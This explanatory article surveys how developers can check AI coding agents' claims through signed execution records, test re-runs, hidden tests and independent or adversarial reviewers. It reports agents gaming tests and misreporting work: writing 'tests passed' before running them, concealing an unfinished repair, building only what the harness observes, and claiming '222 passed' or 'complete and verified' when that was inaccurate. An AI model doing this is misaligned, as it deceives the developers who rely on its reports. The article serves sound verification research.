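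The judge's 55 out of 55 therefore largely reflects how candid the agents were. It also caught all 140 cheats in a set of scripted runs, some deliberately obscured, and flagged none of the 20 decoys. Asking for a final report takes almost no effort, and on this evidence developers should do it, but they should not rely on the answer. The Tornado agent concealed its unfinished repair under a prompt that rewarded completed work, whereas Ghosh's request carried no such incentive and openly invited disclosure.

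### What only the call record showed

In another 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5, the task required the agent to leave a written report and test logs among its files. In five of these runs, the agent's first command wrote both the solution and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed. The agent corrected all five reports before finishing, and none of the 40 final reports contained a false claim.

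A developer who received only the finished files would not know about the five early reports. The agent fixed them, so no harm was done, but they show that it wrote test results before it had any. If one of those sessions had stopped after the first command, the false report would have remained.

Ghosh's automatic scorer at first flagged one of the five and misjudged the others. He corrected two faults in the scorer and rescored the same signed records, and he presents the count of five as an after-the-fact analysis. The study did not meet his registered criterion for going on to a larger one.

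The judge and the record complemented each other in these runs. The judge caught the single cheat, which the scorer missed, while one attempt to use the network appeared only in the operating system's counter. No agent tampered with its transcript, although with 40 runs the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. Ghosh also scripted six kinds of dishonest run to see what different checks would miss. Checks on the report, logs and changed files missed four, checks on a transcript that the agent could edit missed one, and checks on the signed record missed none. Simple keyword rules stood in for the judges in this test, and the scripts show what is possible, not how often real agents do it.

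Ghosh is the study's only author, and he used Tracekit, a logging tool he developed himself. The tasks are single functions with one dominant way to cheat, all the models come from one company, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the agents. The released evidence cannot prove that the signing keys never left the host. Ghosh does report the predictions that failed, and anyone can inspect the code. But the 55 out of 55 result may not carry over to real repositories, given how much worse judges did on the SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

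Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record rather than be replaced by it. Dai and colleagues found that readers were poor at spotting altered records, and prefer a mechanical comparison. These conclusions are compatible because they apply to different problems. Anyone who reads the code with some understanding can see a special case, but finding a missing log entry requires comparing the log with something else.

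### Who keeps such records today

None of the sixteen agent frameworks in Dai and colleagues' audit keeps an execution record that the builder cannot write. Three come closest with append-only logs, one of which has a checksum over its entries, but each framework writes its own log. The audit included Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, but not Claude Code, because its source code is not public.

Developers do not have to wait for the frameworks to change. The researchers put their ledger around five of these harnesses without modifying them. Many teams also already have a CI service that could serve as a second writer.

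A service can pass on such a result as an *attestation*, a signed statement about a particular piece of software, so that others can check it. A widely used format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for software supply chain security. Its test-result attestation has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web link, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. It has no field for coverage, so reporting "90% branch coverage" would require adding one.

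According to the security vendor Xygeni, a related in-toto format called the runtime trace describes system events during a step such as a build, which makes it closer to an execution record. One tool that produces these traces, cicd-sensor, monitors CI jobs and records when monitoring began and ended, so a reader can tell which period the trace covers.

The value of an attestation depends on who issues it. A statement signed by a CI service that the builder cannot control is independent evidence that the service ran the tests. If the builder's own session fills in the fields and holds the key, the signature only protects the builder's claim from later changes. Gradle, which makes build software, offers a tool that generates in-toto attestations automatically but makes signing them optional. *NovaFabric* also notes that supply-chain formats assume a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent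 may edit, test and backtrack in any order. These formats suit a final test of the finished code better than a whole session.

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not specify who must write the logs, so a system that records its own actions seems to satisfy the wording. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs for at least six months, but this does not make them independent.

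These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by its Annex I. An ordinary coding agent will often fall outside both. Yue Zhao points out that whether the duties apply depends on what the agent is used for, and that the article doesn't specify which records, or whose, would settle a particular claim. Two technical standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting approval in September 2026 and may provide some of this detail. Yue Zhao recommends that such guidance require a named second writer to record every important kind of action, and a routine comparison of the two records.

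### What a trace cannot show

Suppose the developer has everything described so far: a ledger outside the harness, a signed entry for the pytest process with exit code 0, and no edits after it. If the builder's 120 tests contain no assertions, every ledger entry is still true and the record still matches the ledger in both directions, but the tests haven't checked any prices. The ledger and the record could also be accurate if the tests expected the wrong prices.

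A process log is only slightly more useful for checking the coverage figure. It can show whether a coverage tool ran, which would expose a builder that reported "90%" without measuring, but it normally can't show whether the tool's settings left out half of the program.

A trace also contains only what it was set up to log. In the "deployed and healthy" session, a process log would show that the health check command ran and succeeded, but not which version of the service answered. Comparing several independent records narrows such gaps, but cannot reveal an event that none of them recorded.

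Even for the activity it covers, a log of model traffic proves only that the model wrote a sentence, not that the sentence is true. Most of what Dai and colleagues' readers quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, reliably attributed to it. To learn whether 120 passing tests would detect a wrong price, someone has to run them on code that charges a wrong price.

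## Re-running the tests and checking the finished software

The developer of the online shop can run the tests instead of asking whether the builder's record of 120 passing tests is genuine. A *re-run* is a new run of the tests by a person, another agent or a CI service, in an environment that the builder does not control.

### What a re-run proves

If all 120 tests pass, the developer knows that they pass now, on this version of the code, in this environment. The result does not show that the builder ran them earlier. If the builder wrote the tests, never ran them and made up the outcome, but its code happens to be sound, the tests will still pass on the re-run and its invented report will appear honest.

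This hardly matters when the developer is deciding whether to ship. That decision depends on the code, and a re-run is better evidence about the code than even a flawless log of the builder's session, which may describe an older version.

The history does matter when nobody can repeat the event, because an execution record can then support a claim that a re-run can't. Suppose the builder also reports a load test in which it sent 5,000 simulated customers through the checkout at once on rented servers, and every page loaded within two seconds. A month later the servers are gone, and a new test on other machines would measure those machines instead. A re-run also can't support a report that someone tried the checkout by hand on last week's version of a phone's browser.

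History also matters to a developer deciding how far to trust the builder's other reports. A builder that guesses one result correctly may guess a later one wrong, and a successful re-run doesn't show whether the builder guessed. A failed re-run also doesn't prove that the report was false when the builder wrote it.

### The procedure

Much of the procedure below appears in Mercer's *AI Coding Agent Says Tests Pass*, a guide on the blog of a company that sells tools for agents. The guide is useful for deciding what to check, but it contains no measurements of how often each problem occurs. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 72 video game programming tasks, scores agents' work in a similar way.

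1. Fix the revision. The developer notes the commit that they would actually merge, which for a pull request is the newest commit on it, and checks out exactly that one. If the builder tidied up the discount function after its last test run and broke it, the tests now fail. This step also exposes tested code that never reached the pull request.

2. Build a clean environment. The developer starts from an empty container and installs only the packages that the repository lists. This exposes a file the builder never committed or a package it installed by hand. In such a case the builder's 120 passes were real, but nobody else can reproduce them from what it delivered.

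3. Restore the original test files. The tests that existed before the session go back over the builder's versions, which exposes any test that the builder deleted or weakened. Settings files need the same treatment, because pytest loads a file named `conftest.py` that can skip tests or change their reported results. The builder's new tests have no earlier version, so the developer runs them separately.

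4. Run the documented command. This is the command in the project's own instructions, which may differ from the one in the builder's report. The developer records the test runner's own exit code. The step exposes runs from the wrong folder, filters that matched no tests, and pipes that hid a failure.

5. Compare the counts. The developer compares the numbers of tests collected, skipped and passed with the 120 in the report. An exit code of 0 isn't enough here, since pytest also returns it after passing 97 tests and skipping 23. A mismatch may still be innocent, because a runner can count one test function with ten different prices as ten tests.

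6. Measure coverage afresh. The developer chooses the tool, the settings and the list of files. This exposes a "90%" that the builder never measured, or one that it reached by leaving out half of the program.

The third step can also produce a false alarm. If the developer asked for a new discount rule, an old test may fail because it still expects the old price, so someone has to read that test before blaming the builder. Che and colleagues avoid most of this problem by separating the files in advance. They copy out the agent's workspace and copy their own frozen files over it as the last step, so any changes the agent made to those files have no effect. In tasks set in real projects, they keep only the files that the agent was asked to write.

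They also apply the principle to the construction of their own benchmark. Agents build the tasks and record how a set of reference solutions scores on each one. A separate review agent then receives the acceptance standard but not the construction notes, and is told to "take no reading reported by the construction side on trust". It must re-run every reference solution in every scenario to get every figure itself, and it returns the task if a single test case disagrees with the record. According to the instructions, reported and measured readings had disagreed more than once during the project, but the instructions don't include how often or by how much. This agent reviews benchmark tasks rather than software for a customer, but a developer could give the same rule to anyone checking the shop's checkout.

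### When an honest builder fails the re-run

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Its result may depend on how quickly another program answers, on a random number or on the order in which the tests run. If the test passes for the builder and then fails for the developer, the builder's report looks false even if it was honest.

In a large test suite, rare accidental failures can cause many honest reports to be rejected. In this invented example, all 120 tests are sound, but each independently fails by accident once in 1,000 runs. The chance that all of them pass is 0.999^120, or about 88.7%, so 11.3% of honest builders would see at least one failure. If 10% of 1,000 reports are false and the re-run catches all of those, the developer rejects 100 false reports and about 102 honest ones.

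Repeating the failed tests reduces the error. Suppose instead that only one test is unreliable, and that it fails by accident in 10% of runs. If the developer runs it three times and rejects the claim only if it fails at least twice, the probability of rejecting an honest builder's claim is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The last column of this table is for a different builder, whose code has a real fault that makes the test fail half the time.

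| The developer rejects the claim if the test fails | Honest builder rejected | Intermittent fault caught |
|---|---|---|
| in a single run | 10% | 50% |
| in at least two of three runs | 2.8% | 50% |
| in all three runs | 0.1% | 12.5% |

All three rules catch a fault that makes the test fail every time. But the rule least likely to penalize honest builders misses seven out of eight intermittent faults, and these can be serious. For example, a checkout that charges the wrong price half the time is plainly broken. It is better to report "failed one run in three" and look for the cause than to apply a rule that counts the result as a pass.

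Repeating the tests doesn't help when the two environments differ in some constant way. A test that expects "£1,800.00" may fail on every run if the developer's container formats numbers in the German style. Three failures in three runs then make a wrong accusation look well founded. A simple control for the older tests is to run them in the same container on the commit from before the session. If the same tests fail there too, the builder did not break them.

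Sometimes a developer can remove the source of the variation. The game engine that Che and colleagues use rebuilds its map of walkable routes in the background, and how long this takes depends on the computer. The same command produced delays of two, three and four frames. With background rebuilding switched off, the delay was always one frame. They accept a task only if the same solution gives bit-for-bit identical results three times, and they discard projects whose variation they can't control. A shop that depends on an outside payment service can't simply discard software whose results vary.

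### Perfect scores and an unused library

Even a flawless re-run has the same weaknesses as its tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the tests were good.

The Microsoft researchers asked coding agents to rebuild a data table for web pages that lets users sort columns, select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to deliver a version for another framework, Angular. They had to build it as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can import, and the task description ruled out "monolithic demos".

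A suite of 222 tests operated the new table in a browser and checked that it behaved like the original, which passes all 222. The tests needed a page that displayed the table, so they ran on a small demo page, which was supposed to use the table from the library.

The agent was GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers tested it in three setups. In one, the agent had no access to the test suite, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards. In the other two, it could run the tests at any time and see their names and results, but not their code. The prompt for one of these two setups described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal"; the other prompt left out that warning and differed in several further details. The researchers ran each combination of model and setup three times, for 18 runs in total.

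The table shows how many of the 222 tests passed in each run. It also shows, beside each set of scores, how many of the four main parts were missing from the library or not used by the demo page.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Parts missing or unused | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Parts missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
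| Free to run them, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Free to run them, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In seven of the twelve runs with access, the agent wrote at least one part, such as sorting, directly into the demo page. In those seven runs, 12 parts existed in the library but the demo never called them, and another 8 were missing from the library. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library. In the shop, the equivalent would be a checkout page that calculates discounts correctly with its own code, while the discount function that the phone app was meant to import does nothing.

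The researchers could not see this from the scores, so they first used a script to trace whether the demo page called the library. They then confirmed the result with an *ablation*, disabling something to see what depends on it. They replaced the library's code for one part with a *no-op*, a function that does nothing, and reran that part's tests.

In the clearest comparison, two runs both scored 222 and passed all 29 tests of column resizing. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, 12 of the 29 tests failed in the Claude run. All 29 still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, because the demo page had never used that code. The researchers did the same for all 12 unused parts, and no test result changed. For three parts that the demo did use, between 7 and 15 tests failed. This is mutation testing with one very large mutant per part. It needs code to disable, so for the 8 missing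 parts the evidence is that the code isn't there.

Re-running the test suite alone would have revealed little wrong with any of these seven deliveries. In two of them, the agent claimed "222 passed" in its closing message, but the researchers got 221 in their scoring run. They don't explain the discrepancy, which could come from a flaky test, a late edit or different environments. In a third, the agent also claimed 222 passes, and the scoring run gave the same number. In its closing message, the agent listed sorting, selection and sizing services among the work it had delivered. These services were in the library, but none of the passing tests exercised them.

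Ma and colleagues argue that the agents adopted the supplied check as their goal, and some of the agents' notes support this. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". But the tests did not force this outcome, since Claude passed all 222 of them with a working library in four of its six runs. The instructions asked for a reusable library but no test checked for one, so the failure is also a gap in requirements coverage. The study covers one task and one harness, and the researchers leave open how common the behaviour is.

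In the runs without access, by contrast, the agents built real libraries, but these failed between 33 and 74 of the 222 browser tests. The agents had checked their work with *unit tests*, which call individual pieces of code and don't operate the table in a browser as a user would. One agent described its work as "complete and verified", but its library failed 57 tests. Another considered testing in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic", and its library failed 33. It also noted that its basic tests passed, so re-running them would probably have confirmed its favourable opinion of its work.

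In the runs with access, neither model wrote any tests of its own. A developer who supplies a suite may therefore get nothing else to re-run.

### Hidden tests as a remedy

A *hidden test* is one that the builder never sees and that someone else runs on the finished work. In *Building to the Test*, the 222 browser tests were fully hidden only in the runs where the agents had no access to them. In those runs, they revealed dozens of missing behaviours that the agents' own tests had not covered.

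Hidden tests can be based on the request instead of the code. Before handing over the job, the shop's developer could write a test in which a non-member in Australia places a 60-pound order and should pay 5 pounds for delivery. The builder that forgot to limit free delivery to the United Kingdom would fail this test. Truthgate's hidden checks worked the same way.

They also show whether a program works beyond the examples the builder tried. In *GameLogicBench*, an agent can run its code in one example scene, while the evaluation uses hidden scenes with different layouts and timing. On 36 of the tasks, Che and colleagues rescored the submitted solutions using only the example scene. Of 488 solutions that had failed the full evaluation, 418 (86%) passed. The gap is probably larger than for ordinary software, because the researchers deliberately made the example easy and the hidden scenes harder.

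Keeping all the scenes but checking only how each game ended let 64 of the 488 failures pass. A game character can reach its goal after walking through a wall, and a test that checks only the goal will miss the error.

Hidden tests lose some of their value each time the developer tells the builder which ones failed. The agents in Ma and colleagues' study saw only test names and results, but that was enough for them to build a page around the tests. In each run where it had access to the suite, Claude ran it between 35 and 114 times. A developer who wants an independent check at the end needs to withhold some tests until then.

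### When the hidden tests are wrong

A hidden test can be wrong, and the builder has no chance to point this out before failing it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from past changes to real projects, and hidden tests decide whether an agent has made the change correctly. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, after an audit led the company to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

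An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents then examined these by running tests and reading the projects' code, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their judgments, 249 were broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher.

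OpenAI describes four main kinds of fault, all of which could occur in the shop. A test is too strict if it requires a function called `apply_code` when the request never gave a name. A request is underspecified if the tests require "ten" and "TEN" to work alike and nothing in the request or the existing code suggests it. A request is misleading if it specifies 10% off and the tests expect 15%. In all three cases, the tests can reject work that does what the developer asked. The fourth fault, low coverage, means the tests can accept incomplete work. If the hidden tests try only one discount code, a builder that implemented only that code will pass.

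The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the investigator agents. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. An agent that reviews hidden tests may therefore be more likely than an engineer to overlook a missing check.

Passes are suspect as well as failures. The best models solved 80.3% of the public tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some of these may have had weak tests, and in others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copying makes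 the benchmark a less reliable measure of a model's ability, but it matters less to a shopkeeper, whose copied discount function may work well.

The code that connects hidden tests to the finished software can also contain errors. In Ma and colleagues' study, the agents without access delivered no demo page for scoring, so the researchers wrote one for each library. One page included keyboard navigation that the library itself lacked, and removing it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

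The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to tests that a developer writes for a particular request. OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the fact that the projects' programmers wrote the tests to check one change and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions. But a developer's test can also be faulty, so a single failure doesn't prove that the builder's work is wrong. Before rejecting the work, the developer should find where the request or existing code sets the requirement being tested. If neither does, the test needs correcting.

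Che and colleagues check their hidden tests before using them. The tests for each game task must accept both a correct solution and a *behaviour-preserving control*, a second version that is written differently but behaves the same in the game. A test that accepts only one way of writing the code will wrongly reject the control. The tests must also reject mutants that each lack one required ability.

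To find out whether checking tests against mutants was worthwhile, the researchers went back to the tests for 36 tasks as they were before any such checking. Those tests missed 127 of 666 mutants and lacked 24 checks across 19 tasks. Adding the missing checks to the tests changed the verdict on only three of the solutions from nine models in two harnesses, all from pass to fail. Either few agents had made the mistakes those checks would catch, or their solutions had already failed for other reasons.

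## The case for and against adversarial verification

Someone has to re-run the tests, write the hidden ones and work out whether a failure is the builder's fault. If the shop's developer has no time for this, they can ask a colleague or another agent to do it, though the result depends a good deal on how they ask.

They could forward the builder's report and ask whether it looks right, but this *second opinion* may be only another reading of the same text. They could instead give an *independent verifier* the code and the original request, without the builder's account, and ask whether the discounts work. This verifier gathers evidence that the builder has not selected. Or they could instruct an *adversarial verifier* to "assume that some discount code gives the wrong price, and find it." Independence and hostility are separate properties, so an agent can attack the builder's claims energetically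 while reading only the files that the builder chose to show it.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers worked out what independence requires long before language models existed. In *independent verification and validation*, or IV&V, a separate organisation checks that a system meets its requirements and serves its intended use. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, publishes the verification and validation standard IEEE 1012, and NASA describes its own practice in an *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023). *Definition of IV&V*, from JDN, the Malaysian government's digital agency, requires the checking organisation to be "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developers.

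Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in the design and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and how, and report to somebody other than the head of development. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the verifiers' budget, so they can't end an inconvenient inquiry by cutting its funds. According to a US National Academies text on IV&V, independence is the most misunderstood feature of the practice, and tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V when they ought to expand it.

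Would a fresh session of the builder's own model qualify? It depends largely on who starts the session.

| Independence | The builder starts the session | The developer's CI service starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Partial: the reviewer has no memory of the work, but it is the same model and learns about the task from the builder | Partial: the reviewer reads the developer's request, but it is still the same model |
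| Managerial | No: the builder writes the prompt and picks the files | Yes, if the builder cannot edit the prompt or the settings |
| Financial | No: the builder decides how long the review may run | Yes, if the developer reserves a budget for it |

A reviewer model from another company has some technical independence, but if the builder starts it and writes its prompt, it has no more managerial independence than a copy of the builder would. A builder that runs its own reviewer also reports the verdict, and can misreport it.

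Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, proposes four kinds of reviewer independence for language models. A reviewer can lack access to the conversation that produced the work, have no memory of earlier reviews, hold a role that is not subordinate to the builder's, or be a different model from the builder. A fresh session provides the first two, CI or the developer can arrange the third, and only the fourth requires a different model.

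### The argument for an adversary

The argument for paying someone to attack the builder's claims rests on four premises.

1. The builder's account is biased towards success.
2. Another party makes different mistakes.
3. A party told to refute a claim looks in places where a party asked to confirm it does not.
4. Checking work is easier than doing it.

If all four premises hold, an adversarial verifier should catch false claims that both the builder and a friendly reader miss, with less effort than doing the work twice. Each premise has experimental support, but also an exception that matters for claims about testing.

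### Is the builder biased towards its own work?

Yang and colleagues classified agents' false claims and found that most overstated success. But users have little reason to complain when an agent understates its success, so a collection of complaints would probably contain mostly overstatements even if agents made both errors equally often.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Self-Attribution Bias* because they varied where a piece of code appeared in a conversation. A model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue, and the benchmark's tests established whether the patch was right. The model then rated the patch's correctness in one of three formats: in a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch, in a follow-up where the patch was in the model's own previous reply, or in the same reply in which it wrote the patch.

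In the new conversation, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the follow-up and 0.89 in the single reply, mainly because the model rated incorrect patches higher. When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the format made them look like the rater's own work. In one test with insecure code, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the repository.

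*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar effect. Models often corrected an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4%, roughly the share of errors it could correct in someone else's text but not in its own. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some corrections, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed.

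Both results give the developer a reason to move the review out of the builder's session, but much less reason to make the reviewer adversarial. Khullar and colleagues point out that the failures they found are fairly easy to avoid by moving the material into a new conversation. Their tasks were also short, so nobody knows how large the bias is after hundreds of tool calls.

It is hard to show that a fresh session finds more errors in practice. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, including Python functions and technical tutorials, and plant five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work, and Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily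 be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session clearly outperformed the single review. Song later found that, for one run of the single review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. An agent session had transcribed the results, and no raw output survived to show whether the reviews were genuine. Without that run, the fresh session's advantage was no longer significant.

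A model might also favour its own work even without any hint of who wrote it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at criteria that a program can check, including some for code. When an output failed a criterion, some judge models were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had produced it themselves. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

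*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a task that removes writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven gave their own choices higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

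Perhaps a judge passes its own failures because it repeats the mistake that caused them. A model that reads "10% off" as applying before tax will write the discount that way and later approve it, with no favouritism involved. Choosing story ingredients has no right answer, so a judge cannot repeat a mistake in this way. If this explanation is correct, much of what looks like self-preference comes from shared mistakes, and hiding the author's name won't prevent it.

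Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on average when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this effect. But in the coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues, naming the author in the prompt barely changed the ratings. The developer loses nothing by leaving the author out of the prompt.

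### Does another party make different mistakes?

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If they tend to miss the same claims, the figure is higher. Writing p for each reviewer's chance of missing a claim and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. Of every 100 false claims, 20 get past the first reviewer. The second reviewer then catches only 8 of those 20, instead of the 16 it would catch if the two reviewers' errors were independent.

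The table extends the example to 1,000 reports, of which 100 are false. Each reviewer also flags 5% of sound reports by mistake, with the same correlation, and the developer investigates any report that either reviewer flags.

| Correlation | False reports that both miss | Sound reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 20 | 45 |
| 0 | 4 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 66 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 |

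A second reviewer with different habits from the first catches more false reports but also raises more false alarms. If the two always reach the same verdict, adding the second reviewer has no effect on either.

In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority output is used. The method needs the versions to fail on different inputs, and software engineers once hoped that failures would be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that more than one failed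 on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. Lecture notes from the University of Washington conclude that extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. Interest in the idea has since revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

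Language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, so there is some benefit to using a verifier from a different company. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

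The 60% is not a value of ρ, because it counts identical answers among joint failures and not how often the failures coincide. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that is closer to it:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. The two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 jointly miss 12% of false claims and jointly catch 72%, so they agree on 84%. Two independent reviewers with the same 20% miss rate would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. The measure gives (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which equals the correlation. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability a model assigns to each answer.

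By the researchers' measure, models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Judge models also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

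These studies used quiz questions, but Song's second experiment tested how well models review work, using the same 150 planted errors. One fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors, and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Thirty-five errors appeared in both reviews, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%).

The mixed pair clearly did better, but not as well as independent reviewers would have. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Also, a program matched findings to errors, and nobody checked the matches by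 hand.

Asking the same model repeatedly is a poor way to get independent opinions. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures how a checker's mistakes cluster when a small model answers one maths question eight times. The correlation was 0.53, so the eight samples carried as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Using a different method may help more than taking another sample. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. On tasks from LiveCodeBench, when two translations were both wrong, they agreed on the same wrong meaning 10.1% of the time if they used the same formal language and 5.7% if they used different ones. In the shop, a reviewer could work out prices from the developer's request with a spreadsheet instead of reading the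 discount function again.

### What does an instruction to refute change?

Directing a reader's attention helps. According to *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a 1995 controlled experiment by Porter and colleagues found that human inspectors who followed specific scenarios caught more faults in requirements than those who read freely or used a checklist. The models that Dai and colleagues used as readers also flagged more false records when the question named the kinds of falsehood to look for, but one of them then flagged most of the honest records too.

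*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested an adversary that attacks the review instead of the code. A main agent writes a program, a reviewer looks for bugs in it, and a critic checks whether the reported bugs are real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, and nobody may edit the program during that time. The main agent then revises the program and a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there is nothing to fix.

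Every role used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qiu and Gill compared the arrangement with simpler ones on LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-PRBench. In SWE-PRBench, another model judges how well the review comments on 100 pull requests match those of the original human reviewers.

| Arrangement | LiveCodeBench, 105 tasks solved | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
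| No review | 77% | | 71.6% |
| The agent criticises its own code | 77% | | |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | |
| Three reviewers and a chair who combines their verdicts | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, with a duty to cite code | | 0.533 | |

On LiveCodeBench, adding one or two reviewers did not improve results. The reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code, and they received the task and the program but no test results, so the outcome is consistent with their making the same mistakes as the writer. The arrangement with a critic solved about ten more tasks than the one without, even though the critic was also a copy. It solved only about five more than the panel of three reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance.

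In one SWE-bench task, a plotting library lost its settings whenever a user cleared a chart. The reviewer accepted a repair that restored the settings afterwards. The critic objected that the fault was in the routine that erased them, and the main agent fixed that routine. The setups without a critic fixed only the symptom and failed the hidden tests.

On SWE-PRBench, however, the same arrangement came last, and Qiu and Gill found a failure they call *false consensus*. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. In another, the reviewer listed one real bug with several vague worries, and the critic agreed with them all and added one more. A developer who saw only the result would have thought that two parties had examined the change and come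 to the same view.

Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts. The critic now had to agree with the reviewer, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern that it couldn't support with such code. If the critic raised only a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that proved or refuted the bug, and keep or drop it accordingly. The score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of any arrangement. They wrote the new rules after studying failures on this benchmark and tested them on the same 100 pull requests, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

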